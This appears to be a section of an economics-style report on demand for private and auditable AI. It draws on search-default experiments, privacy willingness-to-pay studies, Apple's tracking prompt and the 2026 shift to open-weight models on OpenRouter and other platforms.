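To estimate how much each obstacle matters, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results. It resembles the rule from the first section, except that the quality gap is what people believe it to be, which may be wrong. The share of people who leave the default is

**(1 − φ) × S(perceived quality difference − switching cost)**

Here φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their search engine, and S is the fraction of the others who would prefer the alternative, given how good they think it is and how much trouble it is to switch. A rival can therefore lose customers because they don't think about switching, find it too much trouble, or underestimate the rival.

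The switching cost was negligible, at less than half a cent per two weeks. Inattention mattered far more. The estimate of φ is 34%, with a margin of error from 20% to 41%. Before trying Bing, a typical Chrome user would want an estimated $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and after trying it, $2.99. That 21-cent drop changes which search engine a good number of people prefer, because so many are nearly indifferent between the two.

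Removing one barrier can also have little effect while others remain. Only 1.3% of Chrome users use Bing now, but in the model 18% would choose it if they all knew how good it was and all made a choice. Asking everyone to choose, without letting them try Bing first, would raise its share to just 2.7%, because most still think it is worse than it is. Correcting their opinions without getting their attention would raise it to about 12% (0.66 × 18%). A company that removes one barrier and sees little change could therefore be wrong to conclude that nobody wants its product.

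Even so, 82% of Chrome users would still choose Google if all three barriers were removed. Their preference for Google explains more of its market share than the barriers combined.

### Comparing the remedies

The researchers then used the model to simulate how different policies would affect the US desktop search market, counting only Google and Bing. They measured the benefit to consumers in dollars, based on how much payment people in the experiment had wanted for using one search engine instead of the other.

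| Policy | Google's share | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| All three barriers removed (not a practical policy) | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A choice screen in Chrome does little for Bing because people have to choose without ever having used it. If Edge users had to choose as well, Google's share would rise slightly, to 89.1%, and consumers would gain $5.47 a year, because Edge comes with Bing and some of its users would rather have Google. Among the few Bing users in the experiment, 14% switched to Google when asked to choose.

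Making Bing the default everywhere has the largest effect on market share and does the most harm. In Chrome, Bing would get the 34% who never reconsider and 18% of everyone else, or about 46% (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.18). Many of the users who never reconsider would much rather have Google. The loss of $73 is an average over everyone, and it depends on the researchers' decision to cap the strongest preferences at $25 per two weeks. With a cap of $50, the loss would be about $110.

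The delayed choice screen avoids most of this loss, because people use Bing just long enough to learn about it and then have to decide. The net benefit to consumers is close to zero. The model assumes that people go through this once every six years, when they replace their computer. Spread over that time, two weeks of Bing cost the average Chrome user about 54 cents a year, and the better-informed choice afterwards is worth about 61 cents a year. If people replaced their computers every three years, the cost would double and they would lose about 47 cents a year overall. Google's share would still fall by around 15 points, so a regulator who wanted more competition might accept that loss.

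In an article for ProMarket, a website about competition policy, the researchers recommended a version of this policy that would ban dominant companies from buying default positions and require a choice screen after people had had time to learn about the alternative. In *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, Hovenkamp (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. He argues that a dominant company's defaults usually harm consumers when they cover a large share of users, while narrower defaults held by smaller rivals can encourage new competitors. On that view, abolishing all defaults would remove one way for a small company to get noticed.

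An American court took a different route in the government's case against Google. In September 2025, it limited default contracts to one year instead of banning the payments, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Allcott and colleagues estimate that full access to Google's data would raise the rate at which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, but would leave market shares unchanged, because people who never open Bing wouldn't notice that it had improved. They consider this estimate more speculative than the rest, since it comes from Bing's records and not from the experiment.

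These simulations apply the behaviour of a small, unusual group to a whole country. People who take surveys for money may respond more readily to a $10 offer than others would, and participants were younger and better educated than the average American. Adjusting for age, income and education made little difference to the conclusions, but the experiment also left out phones, where switching may be harder, and no adjustment can correct for that. The researchers also had ties to Microsoft and Google. Bing supplied data, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google.

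### An experiment with DuckDuckGo on phones

Bing is no more transparent than Google, so the study measures how people react to an unfamiliar search engine, not how much they value being able to audit one. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, because several of its groups try DuckDuckGo and it includes iPhones as well as computers. The paper describes the design but doesn't give results.

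The experiment has fifteen groups, six on computers and nine on iPhones. Some participants must switch search engines and keep the new one for at least a week, while others may switch back immediately. On the iPhones, a small program can show a list of search engines or set DuckDuckGo as the default. One version of the list puts Google last and another leaves it out. The researchers record people's searches and opinions, and do so again later to see whether any change lasts.

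The most useful comparison for auditable AI would be between participants who read about DuckDuckGo and participants who get it as their default. If information about the service were enough to win users, publishing audits might be enough too. If people stayed only after using it, makers of auditable products would do better to spend their money on free trials and default positions. Neither result alone would show that people stayed for the privacy, since DuckDuckGo also differs from Google in its results and advertising. The researchers ask about quality, usefulness and preferences, which may help separate these motives.

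### What carries over to an AI people have never tried

Few people have used a fully open model such as Apertus, so most people's opinion of one is a guess, like most Google users' opinion of Bing. In the first section's example, a user valued the private assistant's privacy at $5 a month but stayed with the closed product, because they put the private assistant's weaker answers at $4 and the trouble of switching at $2. If a two-week trial showed them that the answers were only $2.50 a month worse, the total cost of switching would fall to $4.50, and they would switch without having learned anything new about privacy.

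A paid trial works only if the product is better than people expect. Bing was, but a trial of a much weaker AI model could confirm people's doubts or make them worse. Two weeks may also be too short to judge a chatbot. Participants searched eleven times a day on average, so they could soon tell whether Bing was good enough. A chatbot that writes good emails during the trial may still fail at a tax question that comes up once a year.

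A trial also can't replace an audit. Bing's privacy rating rose even though users had no evidence that its privacy was better, so a closed assistant with a generous free offer could gain undeserved trust in the same way. The maker of an auditable assistant needs the trial to correct people's opinion of its quality, and independent experts to give them good reason to believe its other claims.

The estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine is less certain to apply to AI. Searches from a browser's address bar go to the default engine without any decision by the user, whereas people who open a chatbot's website or app have already picked one. The estimate probably applies better to assistants built into a phone, a browser or an office program. Switching chatbots may also be harder than switching search engines, because some chatbots remember past conversations and a new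 one starts with none of them.

An auditable assistant could reach many of these inattentive people by becoming the default, as encryption did on WhatsApp, but WhatsApp's users lost nothing by the change. If the assistant were noticeably worse, it would be like Bing in the simulation, with a large market share that included people who would be happier with something else. The $73 loss measures only the search engine's value to the person using it. A default that made AI safer for other people would be worth imposing if that benefit outweighed the users' loss.

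## Experiments that put a price on privacy, and Apple's tracking prompt

The Bing experiment put a price on using a search engine people liked less. Other researchers have tried to put a price on privacy itself by offering people a choice between nearly identical products that differed in price and in what happened to their personal data.

### Batteries with a privacy rating

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, had people in Pittsburgh use their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator online. They included the vibrator as a product most people would rather buy discreetly. Each product cost about $15. Participants received $45 and kept what they didn't spend, so choosing a more expensive shop left them with less money. The search tool listed the cheapest shop first. One group also saw a privacy rating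 of up to four green boxes beside some of the shops, and each step up in privacy cost roughly 25 cents more.

People who saw the ratings paid an average of 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator than people who saw none, a premium of about 4%. In a fuller version of the study, published in 2011, 47.4% of the people who saw ratings bought their batteries from a high-privacy shop, compared with 5.6% of those who saw none, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011). A third group saw the same green boxes but read that they rated the site's accessibility for people with poor sight. Most of that group bought from the cheapest shop, so the boxes alone didn't attract buyers.

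The workshop version is based on only 48 complete sets of answers, and the researchers had screened out applicants who saw little privacy risk in online shopping. The premium also depends on the prices offered, since someone willing to pay $5 for privacy could show it only by choosing a shop that charged about 75 cents more. The 59-cent figure is therefore good evidence that some people will pay for privacy, but not a reliable measure of how much they would pay.

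The software calculated the ratings from the shops' own privacy policies, and nobody checked whether the shops followed them. This further weakness matters for auditable products because participants paid extra for a clearly displayed but unchecked promise.

### One euro for a monthly income

A German experiment had a much less encouraging result. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) let 225 Berlin students buy a DVD from either of two branches of the same retailer. Both branches required a name and address. One also asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, and the other for the year of birth and favourite colour. The two order forms lay side by side.

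When the branch that asked about income was one euro cheaper, 39 of the 42 buyers chose it. When the prices were equal, 15 buyers chose it and 17 chose the other. Everyone gave a plausible income except one student who left it out, so people don't seem to have lied to protect themselves.

The equal-price result is more surprising, because privacy was free. Of the 15 buyers who gave their income anyway, eight said afterwards that they were less willing to reveal it than their favourite colour, and all 13 who gave a clear rating of the shop's privacy practices were dissatisfied. But with only 32 buyers, the result is consistent with anywhere from 36% to 70% of the population preferring the more private shop.

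The studies differ in how easily people could see what they were choosing. The Pittsburgh shoppers had a rating next to each price, while the Berlin students had to notice a different question on a form and work out whether it mattered. Students may also be less sensitive about their income than most adults are. Giving out a mobile number can lead to unwanted calls, and Threatpost (2012) reported that 29% of buyers in a follow-up laboratory experiment paid extra to avoid giving theirs.

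### Starting with privacy or without it

Both experiments rest on the assumption that people place a fixed value on privacy. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested that assumption at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. The researchers offered women who had completed a short survey a choice between a $10 gift card, with purchases that nobody would link to their names, and a $12 gift card, with purchases that the researchers could link to their names.

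Anyone who values anonymity at more than $2 should choose the anonymous $10 card over the $12 card that isn't anonymous, however the researchers present the choice. The researchers varied only which card a woman already held, or which one she read about first.

| Situation | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card and could swap it | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Held neither card, read about the anonymous one first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
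| Held neither card, read about the anonymous one second | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Held the $12 card and could swap it | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

Judging by the top row, half of the shoppers valued anonymity at more than $2. Judging by the bottom row, one in ten did. The effort of swapping can't account for much of this, since both bins of cards were within arm's reach. (The difference between the two middle rows is less certain and could be due to chance.)

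Economists distinguish willingness to accept, the least money a person would take to give something up, from willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get it. The first is usually higher, and the best-supported explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Swapping cards meant losing privacy for women who held the anonymous card and losing money for those who held the $12 card. In a later survey of Americans, *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found an even wider gap. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to give companies access to it. Unlike the choices between gift cards, these answers were hypothetical.

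This makes any single "price of privacy" unreliable. Acquisti and colleagues cite earlier estimates of what Americans would pay for protection from telemarketers, which ran from a few cents to just over $30. A company offering a private chatbot at a higher price should probably use the figure from shoppers who already held the $12 card, because most chatbot users start with a closed product.

### Friends' email addresses and free pizza

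In the best-known experiment of this kind, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received some bitcoin and had to choose a digital wallet to keep it in. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2017, tested how several small influences affected the students' privacy choices.

The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza. Most students gave real addresses even without the offer. A small minority entered false ones to protect their friends, and the offer cut that minority by about half. An article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) said an overwhelming majority chose the pizza, which makes the offer sound more effective than it was.

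The loss of privacy fell on the students' friends, who had no say in it. Most of the benefit of safer AI also falls on people other than the user who chooses it, so the result may be a better guide to demand for safety than to demand for a private assistant. Students who give away a friend's address for nothing might still guard their own conversations.

The students' choice of wallet affected their own privacy, because the wallets differed in who could see the owner's transactions. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and that order influenced which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to those preferences, and reassuring but irrelevant information made them less careful.

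Information did change behaviour in Pittsburgh, where the shoppers already worried about privacy and could read the rating in a second. An explanation of trade-offs takes more thought. If that is why the results differed, an AI company would gain more from showing a simple, trusted rating beside its price than from publishing a long audit report.

### Labels for connected devices

Such ratings could also go on the boxes of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested security and privacy labels in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), an online experiment with 180 people. Participants' answers had financial consequences, and the rules made it in their interest to say truthfully what a device was worth to them.

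Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better practices. The largest premium was for online storage that didn't link the data to the owner's identity. The smallest was for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), mainly because people found it inconvenient. An earlier survey of 1,371 people by the same research group found that a feature could make a device seem less risky without making people more willing to buy it, sometimes because the feature was inconvenient.

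People therefore seem more willing to pay for protection that works in the background than for protection that requires them to do something. If the 4% premium from the battery experiment applied to a $20-a-month AI subscription, it would add 80 cents a month. That might pay for an occasional audit of a service with millions of subscribers, but a small company with 10,000 subscribers would collect only $96,000 a year.

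### An opt-out that almost nobody used

The American advertising industry's AdChoices program, introduced in 2010, left people to find the privacy choice themselves, whereas researchers in the experiments presented it to them. Many online advertisements carried a small icon that led to a website where users could opt out of advertising based on their browsing. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, examined transactions on an advertising exchange and found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an advertisement) came from users who had opted out.

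Some people had probably opted out and lost the setting. The program stored it in a cookie, a small file in the browser, so deleting cookies or changing browsers cancelled it. The users who did opt out also tended to be technologically sophisticated. Both facts suggest that the figure was low in large part because opting out took effort, but we can't tell from it how many people would have refused if asked.

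### Apple asks everyone

Before April 2021, an app could read an iPhone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps, unless the owner had found and turned on a setting called "Limit Ad Tracking". Since then, Apple has required apps to ask permission first, through a prompt with two buttons, "Allow Tracking" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the user refuses or the app never asks, Apple withholds the identifier.

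*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) found that the trackable share of advertising traffic on Apple devices in the United States fell from 73% to 18% after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. Koschella runs an advertising-technology company, but the direction of the result isn't in doubt. This comparison is better than one between Apple and AdChoices because it covers the same kind of device before and after a single change.

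Users could refuse tracking with one tap and at no charge, but app makers lost revenue because advertisers paid 51% more to reach people they could track. If an untracked impression sold for $1 and a tracked one for $1.51, a drop in the tracked share from 73% to 18% would lower the average price from $1.37 (0.73 × 1.51 + 0.27) to $1.09 (0.18 × 1.51 + 0.82). That is a loss of about 20%, close to the 21% that Kraft and colleagues report.

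### Why published opt-in rates run from 4% to 51%

The latest worldwide figure comes from Adjust's *Mobile App Use Grew Globally In 2025 With Continued Move To Multi-Platform* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 38% of users agreed to tracking, up from 35% a year earlier. Other published figures differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Share that allowed tracking |
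|---|---|
| Active users of all apps, in the weeks after launch | 4% in the US, 12% worldwide |
| US ad impressions on Apple devices | 18% |
| All users, including those who can't see the prompt | 30% |
| Users who see the prompt | 38–40% |

The 4% and 12% figures are early data from the analytics company Flurry, reported in IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*. Bauer's *ATT Opt-In Rates* explained at the time that Flurry counted anyone who had switched off all tracking requests in the phone's settings as refusing in every app, including apps that had never asked. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how people respond when an app asks to track them.

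The 30% and 40% both come from the measurement company AppsFlyer. About a quarter of users never see the prompt, because they are children, have restricted accounts or have turned requests off. According to Rosenfelder's *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, 40% of the rest agree, or 30% of all users (0.75 × 40%). If apps had requested permission from the users behind about 60% of advertising traffic, that 30% rate would produce the figure of 18% of traffic (0.6 × 30%). The figures don't contradict each other, though the true breakdown is more complicated because they cover different years and countries.

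Opt-in rates also vary by country and type of app. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) gives 50% for Brazil and 27% for Australia, and 50% for sports games and 14% for education apps. IT Brief UK reports AppsFlyer averages of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, so in some large markets about half of the people asked allow tracking. AppsFlyer and Adjust sell measurement services to advertisers, so they have some interest in showing that tracking remains viable.

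Timing probably helps explain the slow rise. AppsFlyer found that 45% of users agreed to tracking when the prompt came after they had used the app, compared with 36% when it came at the start. Apps choose when to ask, so part of the gap may come from differences between apps.

### The same wishes under three rules

A hypothetical group of 100 people illustrates the effect of the rules. Sixty would rather not be tracked, 40 don't mind and would agree if asked, and one in 20 will go looking for a setting.

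| Rule | Tracked | Not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking is on, with an opt-out that people must find | 97 | 3 |
| Every app asks | 40 | 60 |
| Tracking is off, with an opt-in that people must find | 2 | 98 |

The top and bottom rows mostly measure how few people look for settings, so they are weak evidence that people accept tracking or hate it, respectively. The middle row comes closest to measuring what people want, provided that the question is fair.

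Apple's tracking prompt may not be neutral. Apple also sells advertising, and it uses a gentler prompt to ask for consent to personalised ads in its own apps. In a survey experiment that tried both styles of prompt for Apple and ten other apps, 25% of people agreed to the gentler prompt and 13% to the tracking prompt. The tracking prompt also made people more likely to think, wrongly, that agreeing would give the app their location. Germany's competition authority found that Apple's prompts favoured its own apps, and Apple will change them, according to Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps*, describes a redesigned prompt for the EU, planned for iOS 27.2 and compulsory in five European countries. The new prompt adds an information button, and apps may ask again after a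 year.

If wording can double the rate of agreement, some of the 62% who refuse tracking would have agreed to a friendlier question. The new European prompt should give a better idea of how many.

Users who refuse tracking also get less privacy than they might expect. Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared versions of 1,759 British apps from before and after the change. Apple blocked the advertising identifier, but many apps still collected enough details about the device to recognise it without the identifier, a technique called fingerprinting. Apple forbids this, but a user who taps "Ask App Not to Track" can't see whether the app complies.

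Refusals also did not create a market in which people pay for privacy. PPC Land (2026) reports that the economist Reinhold Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years after the change and found that app makers did not start charging customers instead of tracking them, a shift that lower advertising revenue might have caused. Data collection increased.

### The dispute over the privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the "privacy paradox". In the Berlin experiment, 75% of participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, but nearly everyone sold their income figure for a euro. Some economists conclude from this behaviour that people don't value privacy much.

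The law professor Daniel Solove rejects that inference in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). He argues that people who say they value privacy are talking about privacy in general, but when they hand over a piece of data they are judging one risk in one setting, and that risk may well be small. A student can think a DVD shop will do nothing terrible with an income figure and still care a great deal about medical records. Solove also points out that nobody could manage their privacy with every company that holds data about them, so even people who want privacy can sensibly give up trying. He concludes that the law should restrict what companies do with data, because giving people more choices to manage won't protect them.

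AdChoices and the gift cards support him, since effort and starting position changed behaviour so much. The Berlin students' choices are harder to explain this way. When prices were equal, buying from the private shop took no extra effort, yet almost half of the buyers chose the other shop and were unhappy with its privacy practices. They may have thought the risk trivial, as Solove would suggest, or not have thought about it until they filled in the questionnaire. Apple's prompt is evidence against the opposite view, that people don't care about privacy at all, because such people would have no reason to prefer the refusal button. But refusing is free, so even a preference worth one cent is enough to make someone refuse.

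All of these results would fit a weak preference for privacy in most people and a strong one in a minority. Solove's argument is little help to a company that has to pay for an audit, because a customer who values privacy but won't pay for it brings in no money. Susan Athey, who co-wrote the MIT study and has consulted for Microsoft, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that in her observation firms with better privacy policies generally don't gain customers. The argument matters more for a legislator. People who think a company should protect their data anyway may refuse to pay extra for it and still vote for a law that requires it, so poor sales of private products are weak evidence against such a law.

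## Open-weight AI models and the companies that use them

Companies that build AI into their own products seem more likely than most people to choose an open model. They pay by the token, so they see what each model costs. They employ engineers who can test models, and many can switch models by changing a line of code. Yet in 2025 most of their traffic went to closed models, even where an open-weight model scored about as well for a fraction of the price. That changed in 2026, and by November open-weight models handled about three-quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of AI models through one connection.

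### Why closed models led in 2025

OpenRouter's website is unusually useful to researchers because it shows how many tokens each model handles and at what price. A company with a closed model, such as OpenAI, decides who may sell access to it, but anyone with enough computers can host an open-weight model, so several firms often sell access to the same one and undercut each other.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined OpenRouter's figures with models' scores on standard tests. Closed models handled 80% of the tokens on average but earned more than 95% of the revenue, because they cost about six times as much as open models. Open models scored only about 10% lower on the tests, and they typically caught up with the best closed models within three to six months.

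The economists then identified closed models that scored lower and cost more than at least one open model. They simulated moving every user of such a model to the better open one. Users would have saved $104–146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57–80% of their spending there. Scaled up to the whole market, the preferred estimate is $24.8 billion a year. That figure is quite uncertain, since OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market and its customers may not resemble everyone else's.

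*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses similar data from OpenRouter's website and archived copies of it, and checks many of its findings against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Among models with the same test scores, open ones were about 90% cheaper, but open models' share of tokens stayed below 30% and fell after August 2025. Two of these researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, while Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Bias is unlikely to explain the results, because teams with such different connections found much the same thing.

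Nagle and Yue suggest that buyers may have faced switching costs, trusted familiar brands or disliked foreign models, but their data can't separate these motives. Demirer and colleagues infer that the models differed in ways the tests didn't measure. They also found signs of habit. More than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model.

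### The rise of open-weight models in 2026

According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put their share at 69.1% by about June 2026, counting only tokens from models he could classify as open or closed. Their share reached 73% in the week of 9 November and 78% two weeks later.

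Other companies that pass customers' requests on to AI models recorded a similar change. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models grew from 7% of AI traffic at Vercel, which hosts web applications, in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The share had passed 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Databricks, which manages data for large companies, counts the tokens that customers send through its gateway to models it hosts. Open-weight models' share of those tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l’essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026). Databricks earns money from hosting such models, but other sources also show their share rising.

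| Open-weight share of tokens | OpenRouter | Vercel | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 31% | 7% | – |
| June 2026 | About 69% | 29% | – |
| July 2026 | – | 36% | 7.3% |
| August 2026 | – | 56% | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | About 33% |
| October 2026 | – | Over 70% | – |
| November 2026 | 73–78% | – | 30.9% |

Use of closed models also grew. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Its percentages imply that closed models went from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, a fifteenfold increase, while open-weight models went from 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion. Most of the open-weight traffic is therefore work that no model on OpenRouter was doing a year earlier.

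The columns also differ greatly. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to change models, so its data probably show a shift sooner and more strongly than the rest of the market does. The data omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes closed models look less popular than they are, but they also omit companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* gives a broader estimate, putting open models at 19% of business use, up from 11% a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which makes closed models, so it has reason to prefer a low figure. But it has also invested in OpenRouter, and 19% is believable for businesses as a whole.

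### Tokens, dollars and customers

Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending. On OpenRouter, closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending in 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 14% of estimated spending on Vercel in August. Menlo puts the figure for businesses at 4%.

On Vercel in August, closed models accounted for 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, and open-weight models accounted for the other 14% of spending and 56% of tokens. On average, a closed token therefore cost about 8 times as much as an open-weight one ((86/44) / (14/56) ≈ 8).

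| Source | Open share of use | Open share of spending | Price of closed use relative to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter, 2025 | 20% | Under 5% | About 6 times |
| Menlo Ventures, businesses, 2026 | 19% | 4% | About 6 times |
| Vaughan-Nichols, Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | About 8 times |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | Just over 25% | 8–10 times |

Spending understates how widely companies use open-weight models, while token counts overstate it. Most tokens now come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. An agent usually resends its earlier instructions, files and results at every step, and those tokens are counted again each time. In October 2026 the average request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens if it came from an agent and about 3,500 if it came from a person. Conversations averaged 112 turns for agents and six for people.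 If every turn were a request of average size, one agent's conversation would use as many tokens as 460 human ones. In November agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in 21% of its requests.

A few heavy users can therefore shift the overall token shares. In June 2026, when open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in a live product, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A few popular models can also shift the shares. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed one cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek handling 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, six times as many as any other model.

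### What changed the buyers' minds

A low price can't be the whole reason, because open models were already about 90% cheaper in 2025. Demirer and colleagues also estimated that a 1% price cut raises demand for a model from a particular host by slightly more than 1%. If the whole market behaved that way, the 84% fall in OpenRouter's average price between January and November 2026 would have raised use a little over sixfold, but paid tokens grew 52-fold.

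OpenRouter's first explanation is quality. It says that only a few laboratories had models that could work well as agents in January and February 2026, and that open-weight models became good enough later in the year. Test scores support this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well agents carry out tasks on a computer, the best closed model scored 83.4% in July and the best open one scored 67.9% (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). By September, Mozilla listed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 88.3%, against 88.8% for OpenAI's Sol. Companies ran many of these tests on their own models, so the half-point difference may not mean much, but the 15.5-point gap from July had mostly closed.

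This casts some doubt on the claim that buyers wasted billions in 2025. If open models did well on question-and-answer tests but failed halfway through long tasks, developers who paid more for a closed model may have known about a weakness that the tests didn't measure. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that their method can't detect such differences.

Agents also made the savings larger. Changing a model's name in the code takes a minute, but somebody then has to check that the product still works, and instructions written for one model may suit another badly. That cost is roughly the same whether the company uses the model a little or a lot. Suppose the testing costs $20,000 and the open model is 84% cheaper, as Nagle and Yue found on average:

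| Invented company | Monthly bill with a closed model | Monthly saving | Time to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot on its website | $1,000 | $840 | About 24 months |
| Large team of coding agents | $100,000 | $84,000 | About 7 days |

The first company can reasonably keep its current model even if its engineers know that the open model is just as good, but the second would be foolish not to try the open model.

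Prices on OpenRouter fit this account. In early January, customers running agents paid $1.00 per million tokens, while human users paid $0.82. By November, the price for agents had fallen by 88%, to $0.12, and the price for human users had fallen by half, to $0.41. The customers with the most to save moved furthest towards cheaper tokens. Some of the fall comes from caching, where a host charges less for text the model has already processed, rather than from customers switching models.

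Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that businesses using the most advanced models for everything were "chartering a jet to cross the street." Most companies send routine work to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for hard problems. According to Mozilla, closed models still lead at expert professional work, where the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Kimi K3 implies graders would prefer Fable about 63% of the time. They also lead at finding facts scattered through very long documents, where a Google model scored 89% and a DeepSeek model 41%.

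Some evidence suggests that buyers would leave open models as readily as they adopted them. The open-weight share at Databricks peaked at about a third in September, then levelled off near 31% while OpenAI was cutting its prices, though the timing doesn't prove the cause, as Le Monde Informatique notes. Closed models can also be inexpensive. In Databricks' coding tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both closed, each completed 89.1% of tasks, at an average cost of $0.05 and $1.62 respectively.

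Businesses have also become less loyal to a single AI provider. Among companies using Databricks' gateway, the share that had used only one provider fell from 64% in July to 28% by 2 November. The measure counts every provider a company has tried since 20 July, even once, so this share can only fall. The drop shows that companies are trying alternatives, which habit seems to have prevented in 2025, but it doesn't show that they have divided their work evenly among providers.

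### Airbnb, DoorDash and the Chinese models

Dislike of foreign models now looks like a weak explanation for the 2025 figures, at least among OpenRouter's customers. Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Large American companies also use Chinese models, a practice that alarmed two committees of the US House of Representatives.

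The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China investigated why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, focusing on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, concluded that "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance" were driving adoption, and that no American open-weight model offered what the market wanted at the same price. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the chairmen compared these models to equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great public expense.

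Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so this use doesn't appear in comparisons of AI companies' revenue.

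Open-weight models appeal to companies partly because they offer control. Airbnb could adapt the model to its own customers and choose where to run it. The committees accepted that using American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Germany's public bodies wanted similar control when they adopted Linux. In Mozilla's survey of developers, cost and privacy were the main reasons for choosing a model. SlashData, which ran the survey, adds that buyers prioritized licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%).

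Switching to another model can still be hard for a company that has the weights. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. Nobody can withdraw that model or raise its price, which is an advantage over a closed one. But DoorDash would still need those six months if the government banned the model or an engineer found a serious flaw in it.

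### Whether anyone wanted to look inside

Companies seem to cite the ability to inspect open models less often as a reason for using them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability first among the attractions of open models for companies, but the organization campaigns for these models, and it also attributes much of the growth to price and performance. *Open source in the age of AI*, from the consultancy McKinsey, lists an "often deeper understanding of the underlying model" after cost savings. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of decision-makers reported lower implementation costs than with similar closed tools.

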